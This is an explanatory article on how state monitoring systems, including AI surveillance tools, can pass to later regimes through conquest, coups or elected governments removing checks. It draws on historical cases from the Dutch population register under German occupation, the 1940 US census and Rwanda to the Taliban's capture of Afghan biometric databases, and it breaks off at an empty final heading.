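# AI monitoring infrastructure and the risk of later government capture

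## What government capture means and how a monitoring system changes hands

Modern states keep records of their residents' addresses, taxes, vehicles and criminal convictions. Many also run systems that observe people as they travel and communicate. A state's monitoring infrastructure consists of its records, sensors, software, legal powers and trained staff, and it usually outlasts the government that set it up. The German occupiers of the Netherlands inherited a Dutch population register in 1940, and the Taliban seized American biometric devices in Afghanistan in 2021.

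Government capture happens when control of a state passes to people who are not bound by the checks that applied when the state built its monitoring systems. A check is anything that can stop an official from misusing a file or punish one who does, such as a court, a legislature, an election, a free press or a privacy law. The government that takes over is the successor regime. Government capture is different from "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains influence over the agency that supervises it. An ordinary change of government is not capture either, even if the winning party uses the police databases it inherits in ways its opponents hate, as long as the same courts and privacy law still bind it.

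### Three routes

Foreign conquest is the most straightforward route to capture. An army defeats the state, and the occupier rules by its own orders regardless of the old constitution. In a coup or a revolution, the new rulers come from inside the country. Coup leaders often come from the army or the security services, so they may run part of the monitoring infrastructure before they take the rest.

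In the remaining route, a government wins office lawfully and then dismantles the checks on itself. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, calls this "executive aggrandizement". Cleary and Öztürk (2022), in *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown*, describe leaders taking control of the state bureaucracy, jailing political opponents and persecuting opposition parties. They distinguish this from an "executive coup", in which an elected leader removes the checks all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992 when he closed Congress with the army's support. Aggrandizement is slower and much harder to date. Each step may be a lawful vote, and Bermeo points out that the steps draw legitimacy from the institutions that promoters of democracy value most. Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, attribute part of the process to shifts in the party system that give elected autocrats power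 in the legislature. This matters for monitoring because the majority that should restrain surveillance law can then rewrite it.

In 2016 Bermeo counted open coups among the routes in decline, and Haggard and Kaufman likewise see the threat coming increasingly from duly elected governments. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), finds that coups have since returned in the Sahel, the belt of countries south of the Sahara. It counts 44 countries, home to 41% of the world's people, that were growing more autocratic at the end of 2025, up from 12 in 2005. That figure overstates the number of captures, since it includes states that were already autocracies and have become harsher. It also includes the United States, where V-Dem's measure of the legislature's constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025 while the electoral parts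 of the index held steady, so a country can be some way along this route and still hold normal elections.

### Five parts of a monitoring system

What a successor regime gets depends on the route, and the answer differs for each part of the infrastructure.

Stored records are the files that already exist, on paper or on servers. Sensors and data feeds, such as cameras, plate readers, wiretaps and regular deliveries from private companies, supply new information. For example, the big American telegraph companies passed their traffic to the government from 1945 until the early 1970s under a programme called SHAMROCK. Analysis software sorts and matches what comes in. Legal powers permit officials to collect the data and compel others to hand it over. Trained staff know where everything is and how to use it.

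Azerbaijan's MIRAS platform has all five. The Khar Center (2025) says it links state registry databases to the security agencies' cameras and uses the combined data to predict behaviour and guide operations, under a statute that defines its role. MIRAS illustrates a complete system, but it is not a case of capture, because Azerbaijan was an autocracy before the platform existed.

The table sets out what usually passes to a new ruler. These are tendencies, and a particular case can break any of them.

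| Part | Foreign conquest | Coup or revolution | Elected government that removes checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored records | Pass unless officials destroy or move them in time | Pass almost whole, because there is little warning | Pass whole |
| Sensors and data feeds | Hardware passes; feeds from companies abroad may stop | Pass; local companies face pressure to keep supplying data | Pass and keep running under existing contracts |
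| Analysis software | Passes only with its passwords, licences and servers | Usually passes, though foreign vendors may withdraw support | Passes, with vendor support |
| Legal powers | Matter little, since the occupier issues its own | Remain in force, and decrees widen them | Pass intact, and a friendly legislature can widen them |
| Trained staff | Some flee or hide, others stay at their desks | Most stay, often under the same commanders | Stay, under new heads |

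The elected route transfers the most and offers no obvious moment to destroy the files. Staff would recognize a coup if they saw tanks on the road, but a database administrator whose minister has just replaced two judges probably goes to work as usual. However, while an elected government is still removing checks, a surviving court or newspaper can get in its way, which may be why such governments go after the press early. V-Dem finds media censorship in 32 of the 44 countries and repression of civil society in 30. *Time, Space and Information*, a report by Rogers for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, describes how governments use legal and institutional tools against the media and civil society, which scrutinize power between elections.

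The possibility of capture also makes the usual way of judging surveillance risk less reliable. Recorded Future's *State Digital Surveillance Risk Landscape*, a security company's guide for clients, weighs a country's technical capability together with its oversight, so a state with powerful spyware and strong courts may rate as fairly safe. That approach is sensible for a business traveller this year but less so for judging risk over twenty years, because a new government can severely weaken the oversight in months and keep the spyware.

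### Three dangers

People who worry about capture often run together dangers that call for different remedies.

One danger is that a later government could use old records against the people in them, which requires only the files and someone able to read them. A person's religion, address or party membership can be harmless when a clerk records it and grounds for arrest ten years later, and nobody can go back and change the entry.

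Officials can also point a working monitoring system at new targets, and they hardly need its old records to do so. A city that deletes its license plate readings every night greatly limits the misuse of old readings, but it does almost nothing to prevent this new use, because the cameras would still work the morning after a coup.

Last, monitoring may affect the capture itself, making it easier or harder for someone to seize a state and for the public to take it back. Opponents of a regime have to find one another, meet and plan, and a government that can see them do so can stop them early. The same holds for officers who plot against an elected government, so monitoring could also help prevent a capture. Captures do get reversed. Bermeo judged that the forms of backsliding common in 2016 were easier to reverse than the older ones, and that the dictatorships they led to were shorter-lived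 and less authoritarian. Of the 18 countries that V-Dem counts as democratizing in 2025, ten are "U-turns", in which democracy recovers soon after a decline. If monitoring lowered the odds of a U-turn, it would harm everyone in the country, including people on whom the state holds no file.

### From Frank Church to "turnkey tyranny"

The best-known early statement of the worry came from Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho who in 1975 chaired a Senate committee on abuses by the intelligence agencies. The inquiry grew out of secrets leaked to newspapers (Welna, 2015, *Latest Domestic Surveillance Issues Conjure Up Church Committee's Probe*). On 17 August, Church spoke on NBC's *Meet the Press* (1975) about the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, without naming it. He said the country needed this capability to follow its enemies abroad, but a government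 could turn it on Americans at any time. The danger he had foremost in mind was a capture that nobody could undo. If a dictator ever took charge, he said, the technology could make possible "total tyranny, and there would be no way to fight back" (quoted by the College of Wooster), because the government would be able to learn of even the most careful attempt to organize resistance.

Church ended his warning by asking that the agencies "operate within the law and under proper supervision", as reprinted in The Nation's *Frank Church and the Abyss of Warrantless Wiretapping* (2006). He did not conclude that such systems should not be built, although later writers often quote the speech as a case against building them. When he opened the first public hearing on the NSA on 29 October, he called the value of its work to national security "inestimable".

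The record of that hearing, the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976), shows how little law governed the NSA. No statute established the agency or set its limits. Its only charter was executive directives, which did not define precisely what it could collect. A president could therefore change the limits alone. Church later made the same complaint about President Ford's executive order against assassinations, which any successor could cancel with another order.

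The hearing also produced evidence that officials had already used the system against new targets under elected governments, without any capture. An earlier administration and a former NSA director had favoured using the agency against certain citizens at home, under the Huston plan. The White House never fully carried out the plan, but the NSA had been monitoring some Americans' overseas communications long before it and continued after its revocation. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Lew Allen, dated this "watch list activity" to 1967–73 and told the senators that the NSA did it in response to requests from outside the agency.

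John Tower of Texas, the committee's vice chairman, thought the hearing was a mistake. He said the investigation had found only two major abuses in 23 years, and both had ended. He also thought the senators should focus on who put names on the watch list and why, rather than on the NSA, since a military organization carries out orders more or less mechanically. Tower's count is a fair point about a period in which the checks mostly held, but it cannot show what would happen if they failed, which was the case Church had raised. Tower meant his remark about orders to direct attention away from the NSA, but it also implies a risk, because if the staff do what the policy level tells them, anyone who captures the policy level also controls the staff.

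In 2012, William Binney spoke to James Bamford of *Wired* for an article about a $2 billion NSA data centre in Utah. Binney was a mathematician who had done much to automate the agency's eavesdropping. In a passage quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2012), a digital-rights group, he held his thumb and forefinger close together and said, "We are, like, that far from a turnkey totalitarian state." In contracting, a turnkey plant is one that the builder hands over ready to run. Binney estimated that the NSA had collected 15 to 20 trillion "transactions" since September 2001. The agency's director, General Keith Alexander, appeared to deny the article's main points before a House subcommittee, testifying that the NSA had neither the authority nor the equipment to collect such data inside the United States.

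A year later the *Guardian* published a secret court order under which the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Verizon customers, which is hard to reconcile with at least part of that denial. Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras (2013), in *Edward Snowden*, identified the source on 9 June 2013 as Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency. In the filmed interview that accompanied the article, transcribed in Democracy Now!'s *You're Being Watched* (2013), Snowden argued that policy is the only thing that restrains the surveillance state. He said voters would one day elect a new leader, who would cite some crisis and "flip the switch". The people would then be unable to oppose it, and the result would be "turnkey tyranny". He also warned that once a person falls under suspicion, even by mistake, officials can use stored data to "go back in time" and look for something incriminating.

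The first step in Snowden's argument is too strong, since a court issued the Verizon order. His argument depends most on the claim that the people could do nothing, and he offered no evidence for it. Bermeo's view that modern backsliding is relatively easy to reverse counts against that claim, though probably few of the governments she had in mind had anything like the NSA's reach. The "turnkey" phrase is still in use. EFF's *Shut Down Turnkey Totalitarianism* (2026) is a membership appeal built on Binney's words.

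### What AI monitoring covers

Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, follow the OECD in defining an AI system as a machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence physical or virtual environments. They compare six such systems in countries from the United States to China, and say that AI does not originate authoritarian practices. In their account, AI contributes to surveillance mainly by sharply reducing the cost and labour of watching people at scale.

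Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and compares them with the numbers for faces on file. At a passport gate, it compares the traveller only with the photo in the passport. Live face recognition in a street compares every passer-by with a watch list, and officials can use the same camera to find different people by changing the list. A licence plate reader photographs each passing car, converts the plate to text and stores it with the time and place. Together, a few months of readings can show where a driver sleeps, works and prays.

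Message analysis programs transcribe and translate speech, sort texts by topic, flag chosen phrases and map who writes to whom. Risk scoring models learn from past cases which traits went along with an outcome, such as benefit fraud, and score each new person on how likely that outcome is. Officials choose which outcome the model predicts. If they train it on a list of known protesters, it will score people on how closely they resemble protesters.

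Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest addition. Record linkage joins the entries about one person from separate databases, and a language model lets an officer search them by asking in ordinary words, for example, which people attended a certain rally and have a relative in the civil service. The program drafts an answer from the linked files, but it can make mistakes, such as merging two people with the same name. The same query used to require an analyst who knew how each database was laid out, so the model replaces some of the trained staff that a successor regime would otherwise need to keep.

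Some of these tools are common outside the richest countries. *Rethinking Surveillance through a Democratic Governance Lens* (2025), from the German development agency GIZ, lists Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Serbia, Ghana and Myanmar among the states that have rapidly adopted fingerprint or face recognition over the past five years, for uses including banking, elections and border control.

### Three proposed limits

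Data minimization means collecting only the data a task needs and deleting it when it is no longer needed, which leaves a successor regime fewer old records. Decentralization divides the data, or control over it, among several bodies, so a new ruler who takes over one of them does not get everything. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers vote to renew it.

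## Population registers and police files used by later rulers, 1933 to 1994

The Dutch population register is probably the most cited case of records falling into the wrong hands. After invading in 1940, the Germans had to have a list of Jews made, and Dutch civil servants helped at nearly every step. People often tell the story as if the list already existed.

### The Dutch register

Dutch municipalities had kept population registers under uniform rules since 1850. Residents had to report changes of address or marital status, and a State Inspectorate of Population Registers supervised the clerks. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (Tammes, 2009) traces the registers from bound address books to loose family cards and then, in 1938, to a personal card for each resident. That year H. W. Methorst, then director of the Central Bureau of Statistics, wrote that the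 new system would follow everyone "from cradle to grave". According to *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), he expected it to simplify municipal administration and help social research. The cards also recorded religion, so a Jewish resident might be listed as a member of the Dutch or the Portuguese Israelite congregation.

Germany invaded the Netherlands in May 1940. By June, officials in the province of Zeeland were drawing up lists of Jewish residents, before anyone had issued an order. The German administration first planned to compile a separate national register of Jews, the *Judenprotokoll*, from the municipal cards. This would not have required the cooperation of Jews, and mayors would have kept the register up to date.

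Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant who headed the Inspectorate, advised against it. The cards showed who belonged to a congregation, but the Nazis classified people by their grandparents, so clerks would need years to trace everyone's descent through the older registers. Lentz also warned that the Security Police lacked the expertise to run such a register and would soon muddle it. The Germans gave up the plan and decided to make Jews register themselves.

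Tammes takes this exchange from Lentz's recollections in the file on him from the post-war purge of officials, when he had a record to defend. His account does fit what the Germans did next. However, the Arolsen Archives' *Index card from the Jewish Council card file in Amsterdam* says the Dutch authorities had exact information on the religion of people's grandparents. Both accounts can be true if the information was in the old registers but nobody could get it out quickly. Either way, Lentz's objection protected no one, because it led to a far more complete list than the cards could have yielded.

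In *Ondergang*, the historian Jacques Presser (1965) counts nine drafts of the decree by late November 1940. An early one would have required every Jew to fix a sign to the exact geometric centre of the front door. K. J. Frederiks, the senior civil servant at the Interior Ministry, wrote a letter objecting to the measure on principle and hoped the Germans would drop it. In the same letter he pointed out that his ministry was preparing an identity card that might serve their purpose. In November one of his department heads asked why municipal offices needed a separate list of Jews, when special tabs on the existing cards would show at a glance who was Jewish. A Dutch official thus suggested the tab, perhaps the best-remembered detail of the system, to make a measure he opposed more practical.

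The *Regulation of the Reichskommissar concerning the obligatory registration of people* (10 January 1941; extract in Lernen aus der Geschichte) required anyone in the occupied Netherlands with even one Jewish grandparent to register. A grandparent counted as Jewish if he or she had ever belonged to a Jewish religious community. People had four weeks to register, or ten in Amsterdam, and those who failed to do so faced up to five years in prison and the loss of their property. Municipal staff compared the answers to the form's 20 questions with each person's personal card. They marked the card "J" for a person the Germans counted as a full Jew, "B I" for someone with two Jewish grandparents, or "B II" for someone with one, then clipped on a black tab with the same letters in white.

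Almost everyone complied. Presser looked for people who had refused and found none, though he assumed there were some. Most of those who registered had no idea of the danger, while some registered out of pride and others out of fear. He and Tammes also report that people knew they were already on so many cards that staying away seemed pointless. So the old register helped the Germans even though they had given up on compiling their list from it. Just after the Dutch surrender, a Professor Posthumus had offered to make the Amsterdam Jewish community's own registration system disappear, but his offer was immediately refused.

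Seltzer and Anderson note that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registration. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Presser's findings, and Arolsen reports that 22,000 people of foreign origin were registered. Refugees may have been quicker to hide because they had seen the Nazis at work before.

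Lentz rented a Hollerith machine, which sorts and counts punched cards, to process the forms. Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register* gives the August 1941 result as 140,552 Jews, 14,549 "half-Jews" and 5,719 "quarter-Jews", 160,820 people in all. On 21 August Lentz was still writing to mayors about missing forms, and some 600 more arrived by 1 October. The officials had expected between 200,000 and 250,000 registrations, and Lentz attributed the shortfall to a poor estimate rather than evasion. Tammes, who read the surviving correspondence between the Inspectorate and the mayors, found no municipality that had sabotaged the work. One mayor was late because his town did not subscribe to the government gazette and he had not heard of the decree.

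### What the occupiers inherited and what they added

By 1942 many of the addresses on the forms were out of date, but the municipal registers had current ones because residents were still reporting their moves. Friedrich Wimmer, a senior German administrator, had valued the central register's close link to the municipal ones because it would pick up changes of address quickly. Between February and June, provincial commissioners passed on German requests for lists of Jewish residents with exact addresses. The last round of lists was due by 15 July, in German, in alphabetical order and in five copies. They went to the Central Office for Jewish Emigration, the German agency that organized the deportations. The first trains left that month. Most people received a summons by post at the listed address, or police came to the door. The Germans deported 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands and murdered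 about 102,000 of them, according to Lernen aus der Geschichte.

The new data also allowed the Germans to check people's claims. Jews married to non-Jews were exempt from deportation, and a count of the 1941 forms found 18,886 such people. The Inspectorate distrusted the figure, partly because people had often misread the questions on marriage. In September 1942 it had mayors collect a new declaration from everyone who claimed a mixed marriage, and by late November only about 9,500 people had made one. Some people, such as men without children, did not qualify to declare, so the gap between the two figures does not measure false claims. Tammes still thinks thousands more people might have been eligible for exemption if there had been no count.

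The identity card was also new. Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory* describes Lentz's design of April 1941, which had a photograph, a fingerprint, a unique number and special inks and paper. Officials later stamped a "J" on the cards of Jews. An ordinary policeman could catch even a near-perfect forgery by checking its number against the population register. To get around this check, a civil servant had to be willing to enter an invented person in the register.

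| Element | Origin | Role in the persecution |
|---|---|---|
| Personal cards with current addresses | Inherited | Source of the 1942 address lists |
| Duty to report a move | Inherited; from October 1941 Jews also needed a permit to move | Kept the addresses current |
| Entry for religious congregation | Inherited | Too little for the Nazi definition; basis of a 1942 search for people who had not registered |
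| Clerks, mayors and Inspectorate | Inherited | Ran the registration and corrected the forms |
| Data on Jewish grandparents | Collected in 1941 | Decided whom the measures covered |
| "J" marks and tabs | Added to inherited cards in 1941 | Made the cards quick to pick out |
| Identity card | Introduced in 1941 | Let police identify Jews in the street |

The occupiers mostly had to collect the most sensitive facts themselves, which they did within months by ordering the people concerned to supply them. In wartime, it would have been much harder to create an address system covering the entire population and train a staff to run it. A register with no entry for religion would have made the 1942 search harder, but it would still have given the Germans the addresses.

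### German police files after 1933

Germany's own registers were older and had closer ties to the police. *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* (2020) argues against treating them mainly as instruments of the Holocaust. They kept their original security function, but as the state took on more tasks, its civilian offices came to depend on them too. Prussia, the largest German state, had already overhauled its registration rules under a democratic government in 1930, so the new rules it issued in April 1933, less than three months after Hitler became chancellor, were less sinister than their date suggests. By the day after the Nuremberg Laws were passed in September 1935, Prussian officials were dealing with how police registration offices should use the results of surveys of people's race. They were limited by how much paper they could store, send and search.

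The police also kept files on groups they regarded as criminal. Sex between men had been an offence throughout Germany since the 1870s, and police in several cities kept lists of men they suspected. In October 1934 the Gestapo, the political police, ordered forces across the country to send in these lists. The Munich police had run a central file on Roma and Sinti since 1899, and in 1938 it became the core of a national office in Berlin. The police had gathered these names under the German Empire and the Weimar Republic, when the courts still functioned. The Nazi state then added many more, as it later did in the Netherlands.

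### The 1940 US census

American officials repurposed census data during the Second World War though no one had captured the state. The same president was in office before and after they did so, Congress and the courts were working normally, and the officials who wanted the data made an effort to change the law.

The census law of 1929 limited people's answers to statistical use and barred anyone outside the Census Office from seeing individual returns. It also forbade using the information to the detriment of the person it concerned. Anderson and Seltzer, in *Discussion*, describe how these protections failed. In late 1939 the Justice Department and military intelligence drafted an amendment that would let the FBI and the intelligence services read individual returns. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, complained that the Census Bureau kept refusing his requests. The Bureau's director,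 Austin, opposed the amendment, and the government dropped it early in 1940 for fear that people would not answer the coming census.

Austin retired under pressure a year later. His successor, J. C. Capt, was working to change the law within days of taking over. A bill passed the Senate in 1941 but stalled in the House. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, Capt asked for an executive order, failed to get one, and then got an amendment added to the Second War Powers Act, which became law in March 1942. The 1929 promise had held while the Bureau's director was willing to defend it, but the government could replace the director.

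The Bureau had begun supplying data before the new law. Two days after Pearl Harbor, it published the first of several special tables on people of Japanese ancestry. In January 1942 it sent the army figures for each census tract, and it later provided maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent one of its senior statisticians, Calvert Dedrick, to San Francisco to help with the removal. Seltzer and Anderson call such figures "mesodata", meaning statistics for areas small enough for people in the field to act on. The maps named no one, so they broke no explicit rule. In LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible*, Kenneth Prewitt, who later headed the Bureau, explains that the maps showed officials which blocks to go to.

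For decades the Bureau denied that it had also handed over names. From the 1960 census on, it cited its supposed refusal to do so in 1942 as proof that the public could trust it. Okamura disputed that story before the federal commission on the internment, in *The Myth of Census Confidentiality*. In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson could find no definitive evidence of a release, but six years later they found it. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports on memos showing that in August 1943 the Treasury Secretary asked, on behalf of the Secret Service, for the names and locations of everyone of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. The Bureau supplied them within seven days. The stated reason for the request was a threat against President Roosevelt, made 17 months earlier by a man who had since been hospitalized with schizophrenia.

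Seltzer guessed from the speed of the reply that such requests were routine, but the memos mention no release of Japanese American names for any other part of the country. The researchers could not tell whether the Secret Service had watched anyone on the list. The 1942 act made the disclosure legal, and confidentiality returned in 1947. The best-documented use of census data is therefore the block counts that helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

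Hoover had wanted the census returns to investigate individuals, but in 1942 he argued that the case for removing everyone had not been made. A naval intelligence officer who had studied the community agreed. The government went ahead anyway, and the commission later blamed race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership.

Seltzer and Anderson group Capt and Lentz together in asking why officials cooperate, although the two men worked for very different governments and the consequences of their work differed enormously in scale. In the twentieth-century cases the researchers studied, ideology, patriotism and fear seemed to matter less than "bureaucratic opportunism and professional zeal". Capt told Dedrick not to let old Bureau habits get in his way, and reminded him that the Bureau should get public credit for its work. Lentz wrote with satisfaction in January 1941 that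 a measure he had urged on the Germans would save the state tens of thousands of guilders. On this evidence, a successor regime can often rely on capable people who want their system to be used, so it does not have to fill the registry with its own supporters.

### Rwandan registers and identity cards

Several rulers with opposite aims used Rwanda's population register. Seltzer and Anderson trace it to the Belgian colonial administration, which in the 1930s used registration to help fix each person's identity as Hutu or Tutsi, categories that had been fairly loose until then. The Belgians first favoured the Tutsi, on pseudoscientific racial grounds. In 1959 they switched their support to the Hutu but kept the register and its accompanying identity cards. Rwanda's governments kept both after independence in 1962.

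The system was still running in April 1994, when the genocide of the Tutsi began. Each commune, the local unit of government, reported its population by ethnicity every month. It also listed individual births, deaths, marriages and moves, and once a year it listed everybody. Copies went to the prefecture and to the capital, Kigali. At roadblocks, militiamen demanded identity cards and killed people whose cards read "Tutsi".

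The evidence that the killers used the identity cards is stronger than the evidence that they used the register behind them. Seltzer and Anderson state that the organizers used information from the register to plan the killings and help carry them out, but concede in the same article that the register's role had "yet to be spelled out in detail". A list may have added little where neighbours already knew who was Tutsi, while a card could identify someone as Tutsi to strangers at a roadblock.

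Registration in Rwanda also helped make the division between Hutu and Tutsi as rigid as it was, whereas Lentz's clerks in the Netherlands applied a German definition to people who mostly knew already that they were Jewish or had Jewish relatives. Anyone who objected in the 1930s that the ethnic entry might become dangerous would have had to imagine a government that hated the Tutsi, whom the Belgians then favoured.

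### When a democracy inherits the files

The files of East Germany's secret police, the Ministry for State Security or Stasi, passed to a state with more checks on its power than the one that had compiled them. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, citizens occupied Stasi offices, partly to stop officers from destroying the records. Some politicians wanted to lock the files away, but the reunified country's parliament passed the Stasi Records Act in December 1991, and from January 1992 people could read what the Stasi had written about them.

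The law gave the Stasi's files to a separate agency rather than to the police, and it generally forbids anyone to use the information against people the Stasi had spied on. Public employers could also ask whether an employee had worked for the Stasi. The new state therefore repurposed the records as thoroughly as any regime covered here, but mostly to benefit the people in them.

In 1941 the Jewish Council in Amsterdam, which the Germans had set up, began a card index of Jews on German orders. After the war the Netherlands Red Cross used it to find out what had happened to people and to tell their relatives. Seltzer and Anderson add that prosecutors have used population data as evidence of human rights abuses. If the Stasi's officers had burned everything in 1989, its victims would have lost the proof of what it did to them. But the Stasi had already used the files to harm them, and a law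 passed in 1991 could not undo that.

### How far case histories can be trusted

A good case history can establish that officials used a record, and how. Surviving letters about the Dutch address lists of 1942 show who asked, who answered and by what date, but not how many people would have lived if the registers had not existed. The occupiers had other ways to find people, including informers, the local police and the Jewish congregations' own membership lists. Tammes compared death rates across occupied countries and Dutch municipalities and found that registration had no significant effect.

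Seltzer and Anderson also warn that the ten cases in their survey, six of them from the Holocaust, may not be representative. They chose cases where someone had documented a misuse, or an attempt to extend a data system where misuse was highly likely. The survey therefore cannot show how often population registers lead to disaster, and many countries have kept them for generations without anything comparable.

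The historical record also undercounts misuse, because officials who misuse records seldom reveal it. The Census Bureau had no record of the names it handed over in 1943. Historians learned of the disclosure in 2007, because the Commerce Department's chief clerk had kept copies of the memos.

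## Digital systems that changed hands in Afghanistan and Myanmar in 2021

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, and the Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August. Both countries had recently moved many of their records onto computers. Both countries' new rulers came from inside the country, but foreign governments had paid for much of Afghanistan's digital infrastructure, and the United States ran part of it. The Taliban could therefore occupy a ministry and still be unable to open its files.

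### Six Afghan databases

*New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, published by Human Rights Watch in March 2022, is the most detailed account of what the Taliban took over. Biometric systems identify people by physical features such as fingerprints or iris patterns. The researchers interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the country's systems well, including six judges, along with five foreign privacy and human rights researchers, three UN staff members and two American officers who had served in Afghanistan. They also wrote to the main donors and three contractors. One company replied on condition that its answer not be published, and the Taliban did not reply. The findings therefore come mostly from people who had used the systems or helped to run them before August 2021, and hardly any come from people who had seen the servers since.

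| System | What it held | Who paid | Where the data sat | Taliban access, as of March 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National identity card (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, job, religion, ethnicity, tribal links | Donors including the US, the EU and the World Bank | Ministry staff searched it from Kabul and seven regions | Assumed; no documented search |
| US military database (ABIS) | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan, from detainees to workers on US projects | US Defense Department | Remote servers, plus some profiles on handheld devices | Some devices captured; central database doubtful |
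| Afghan police database (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers, police and criminal suspects | Afghan government, with FBI support | Interior Ministry | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Addresses, relatives, character witnesses, link to biometrics | US Defense Department | Interior Ministry and, by some accounts, Defence Ministry | Disputed |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details on its own staff | The US funded the whole service | The service's Kabul headquarters | Suspected |
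| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | Possibly the EU, in part | Supreme Court in Kabul, the judges believed | Suspected |

The army and police payroll was probably the most dangerous of these. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan's highly detailed biometric databases*, a trade site's summary of an investigation by MIT Technology Review, puts it at about half a million records, each with at least 40 fields. A recruit's file named his relatives and the two people who had vouched for him, so it exposed people who had never served. The payroll also showed who had worked for the old government, which was the most sensitive fact, so the Taliban, unlike the German occupiers of the Netherlands, did not have to collect it themselves.

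Human Rights Watch writes in its opening line that the Taliban "control" the systems, but its findings on each one are more cautious, as the last column shows. News coverage sometimes dropped this caution. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* reported that Human Rights Watch had "confirmed" Taliban control of the court payroll and of the army and police biometric systems.

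Accounts conflict on whether the Taliban gained access to the army payroll system. A UN development official told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system" because they were now the government. They did own the systems, but that does not establish that anyone could log in. Technology officers in both ministries and a senior employee of Netlinks, the Afghan company that managed the payroll, told a former government adviser that staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell. They believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. The adviser's account is second-hand, but his sources worked with the system.

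In *Policy Context Review*, an assessment for the British government, Rimmer (2025), a retired intelligence official, says that the payroll and service details of soldiers and police did pass to the Taliban. The assessment's description of the database relies on a press article from August 2021, and it does not address the reported cut-off. Both accounts may be partly right. Rimmer points out that soldiers drew their pay through Kabul Bank and went to military hospitals, and that the bank and hospital records also changed hands. A successor regime without access to the main database could still learn a good deal from the bank's records.

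### The handheld scanners

The devices that caused the first alarm held much less data. Within days of the fall of Kabul, The Intercept reported that the Taliban had seized HIIDE devices, portable scanners that American troops used to collect fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. It cited an official at a US special operations command and three former military personnel. One contractor recalled processing thousands of local people a day. On 20 August the National Security Archive (2021), a research group in Washington, wrote that the biometrics would probably help the Taliban persecute thousands of Afghans. The next day a Taliban commander, Nawazuddin Haqqani, boasted to an American news site that his unit was already using the scanners to search national databases for journalists and "so-called human rights people".

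Haqqani had an obvious reason to frighten people, and the design of the devices makes his claim doubtful. The scanners normally consulted a central database, and most of the data stayed on secure remote servers. The two American officers told Human Rights Watch that each device could also store at least several thousand profiles, including the US agency a person worked for. A captured scanner was therefore a serious threat to people who had worked near the base where soldiers had used it, but much less of a threat to everyone else. A special operations veteran told The Intercept that Pakistan's intelligence service had the equipment to process the data and the Taliban did not, though nobody has shown that Pakistan helped.

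The Taliban had also used such technology before they took power in 2021. In 2016 and 2017, Afghan journalists reported that fighters were stopping buses, checking passengers with biometric scanners and killing those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that it is unclear where they got the data. The attacks suggest that an armed group can exploit a state's records without capturing the state, perhaps through a bribe or a stolen device.

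### The commander and the judge

A former military commander told Human Rights Watch that Taliban forces stormed his house one night in early November 2021 and held him for 12 days. They took his fingerprints and scanned his irises with a HIIDE, which he recognized from his own training. His captors said they were checking whether he had been in the military and would kill him if they confirmed it. They found no match and let him go.

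His account is good evidence that the Taliban had a working scanner, could operate it, and were willing to kill based on the result, but it does little to show that they could search the national databases. The police database was supposed to hold army members' fingerprints, so a search of it would probably have found him. Biometric Update's *Evidence of Taliban attempting biometric searches leaves data access unclear* suggests that the failed match may mean something had prevented misuse. The scanner may have searched only its own memory. But a commander whose prints had matched would probably not have lived to give an interview, so testimony like his will tend to leave out successful matches.

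The other much-cited story came from a judge known for her work against domestic violence. She said that on the night the Taliban took her city, they stormed her home, which she had already fled, and then went to her mother's house looking for her. "Those details were only in the Supreme Court system," she said. She may be right about the records, but a neighbour, relative or colleague could also have known where her mother lived. If the second visit came that same night, her explanation also requires the Taliban to have got into a payroll server within hours of reaching her city, and the judges thought that server was in Kabul.

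All six judges believed that the Taliban were using the payroll to find them or their colleagues. They shared a screenshot from a Telegram group about a judge in Bamiyan whom Taliban officials had arrested when he tried to renew his passport. Group members said the officials had identified him by his fingerprints. The account reached the researchers through several people, and a passport clerk could have recognized him instead.

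Two less famous accounts show more clearly how the Taliban went after people whose help they needed to use the systems. In late November 2021, a court administrator told a judge that the Taliban had called him to the courthouse and ordered him to hand over his password to the database of criminal cases. A person who knew one of the six systems said the Taliban had detained two senior employees of its maintenance company to force the company to keep it running, but the company refused.

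Fear may lead people in hiding to blame biometrics when armed men find them through an informer, because they have every reason to suspect a database and no way to check. Fear also keeps deaths out of the record. *Records of extrajudicial killings and other abuse*, by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a New York Times documentary that counted 490 former officials and security personnel killed or forcibly disappeared in the first six months. The filmmakers thought that many more killings had gone unverified because relatives were too afraid to speak. Rimmer heard that Taliban members sometimes took people's phones before beating them, so that nobody could film the beatings.

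### What the Taliban used to find people

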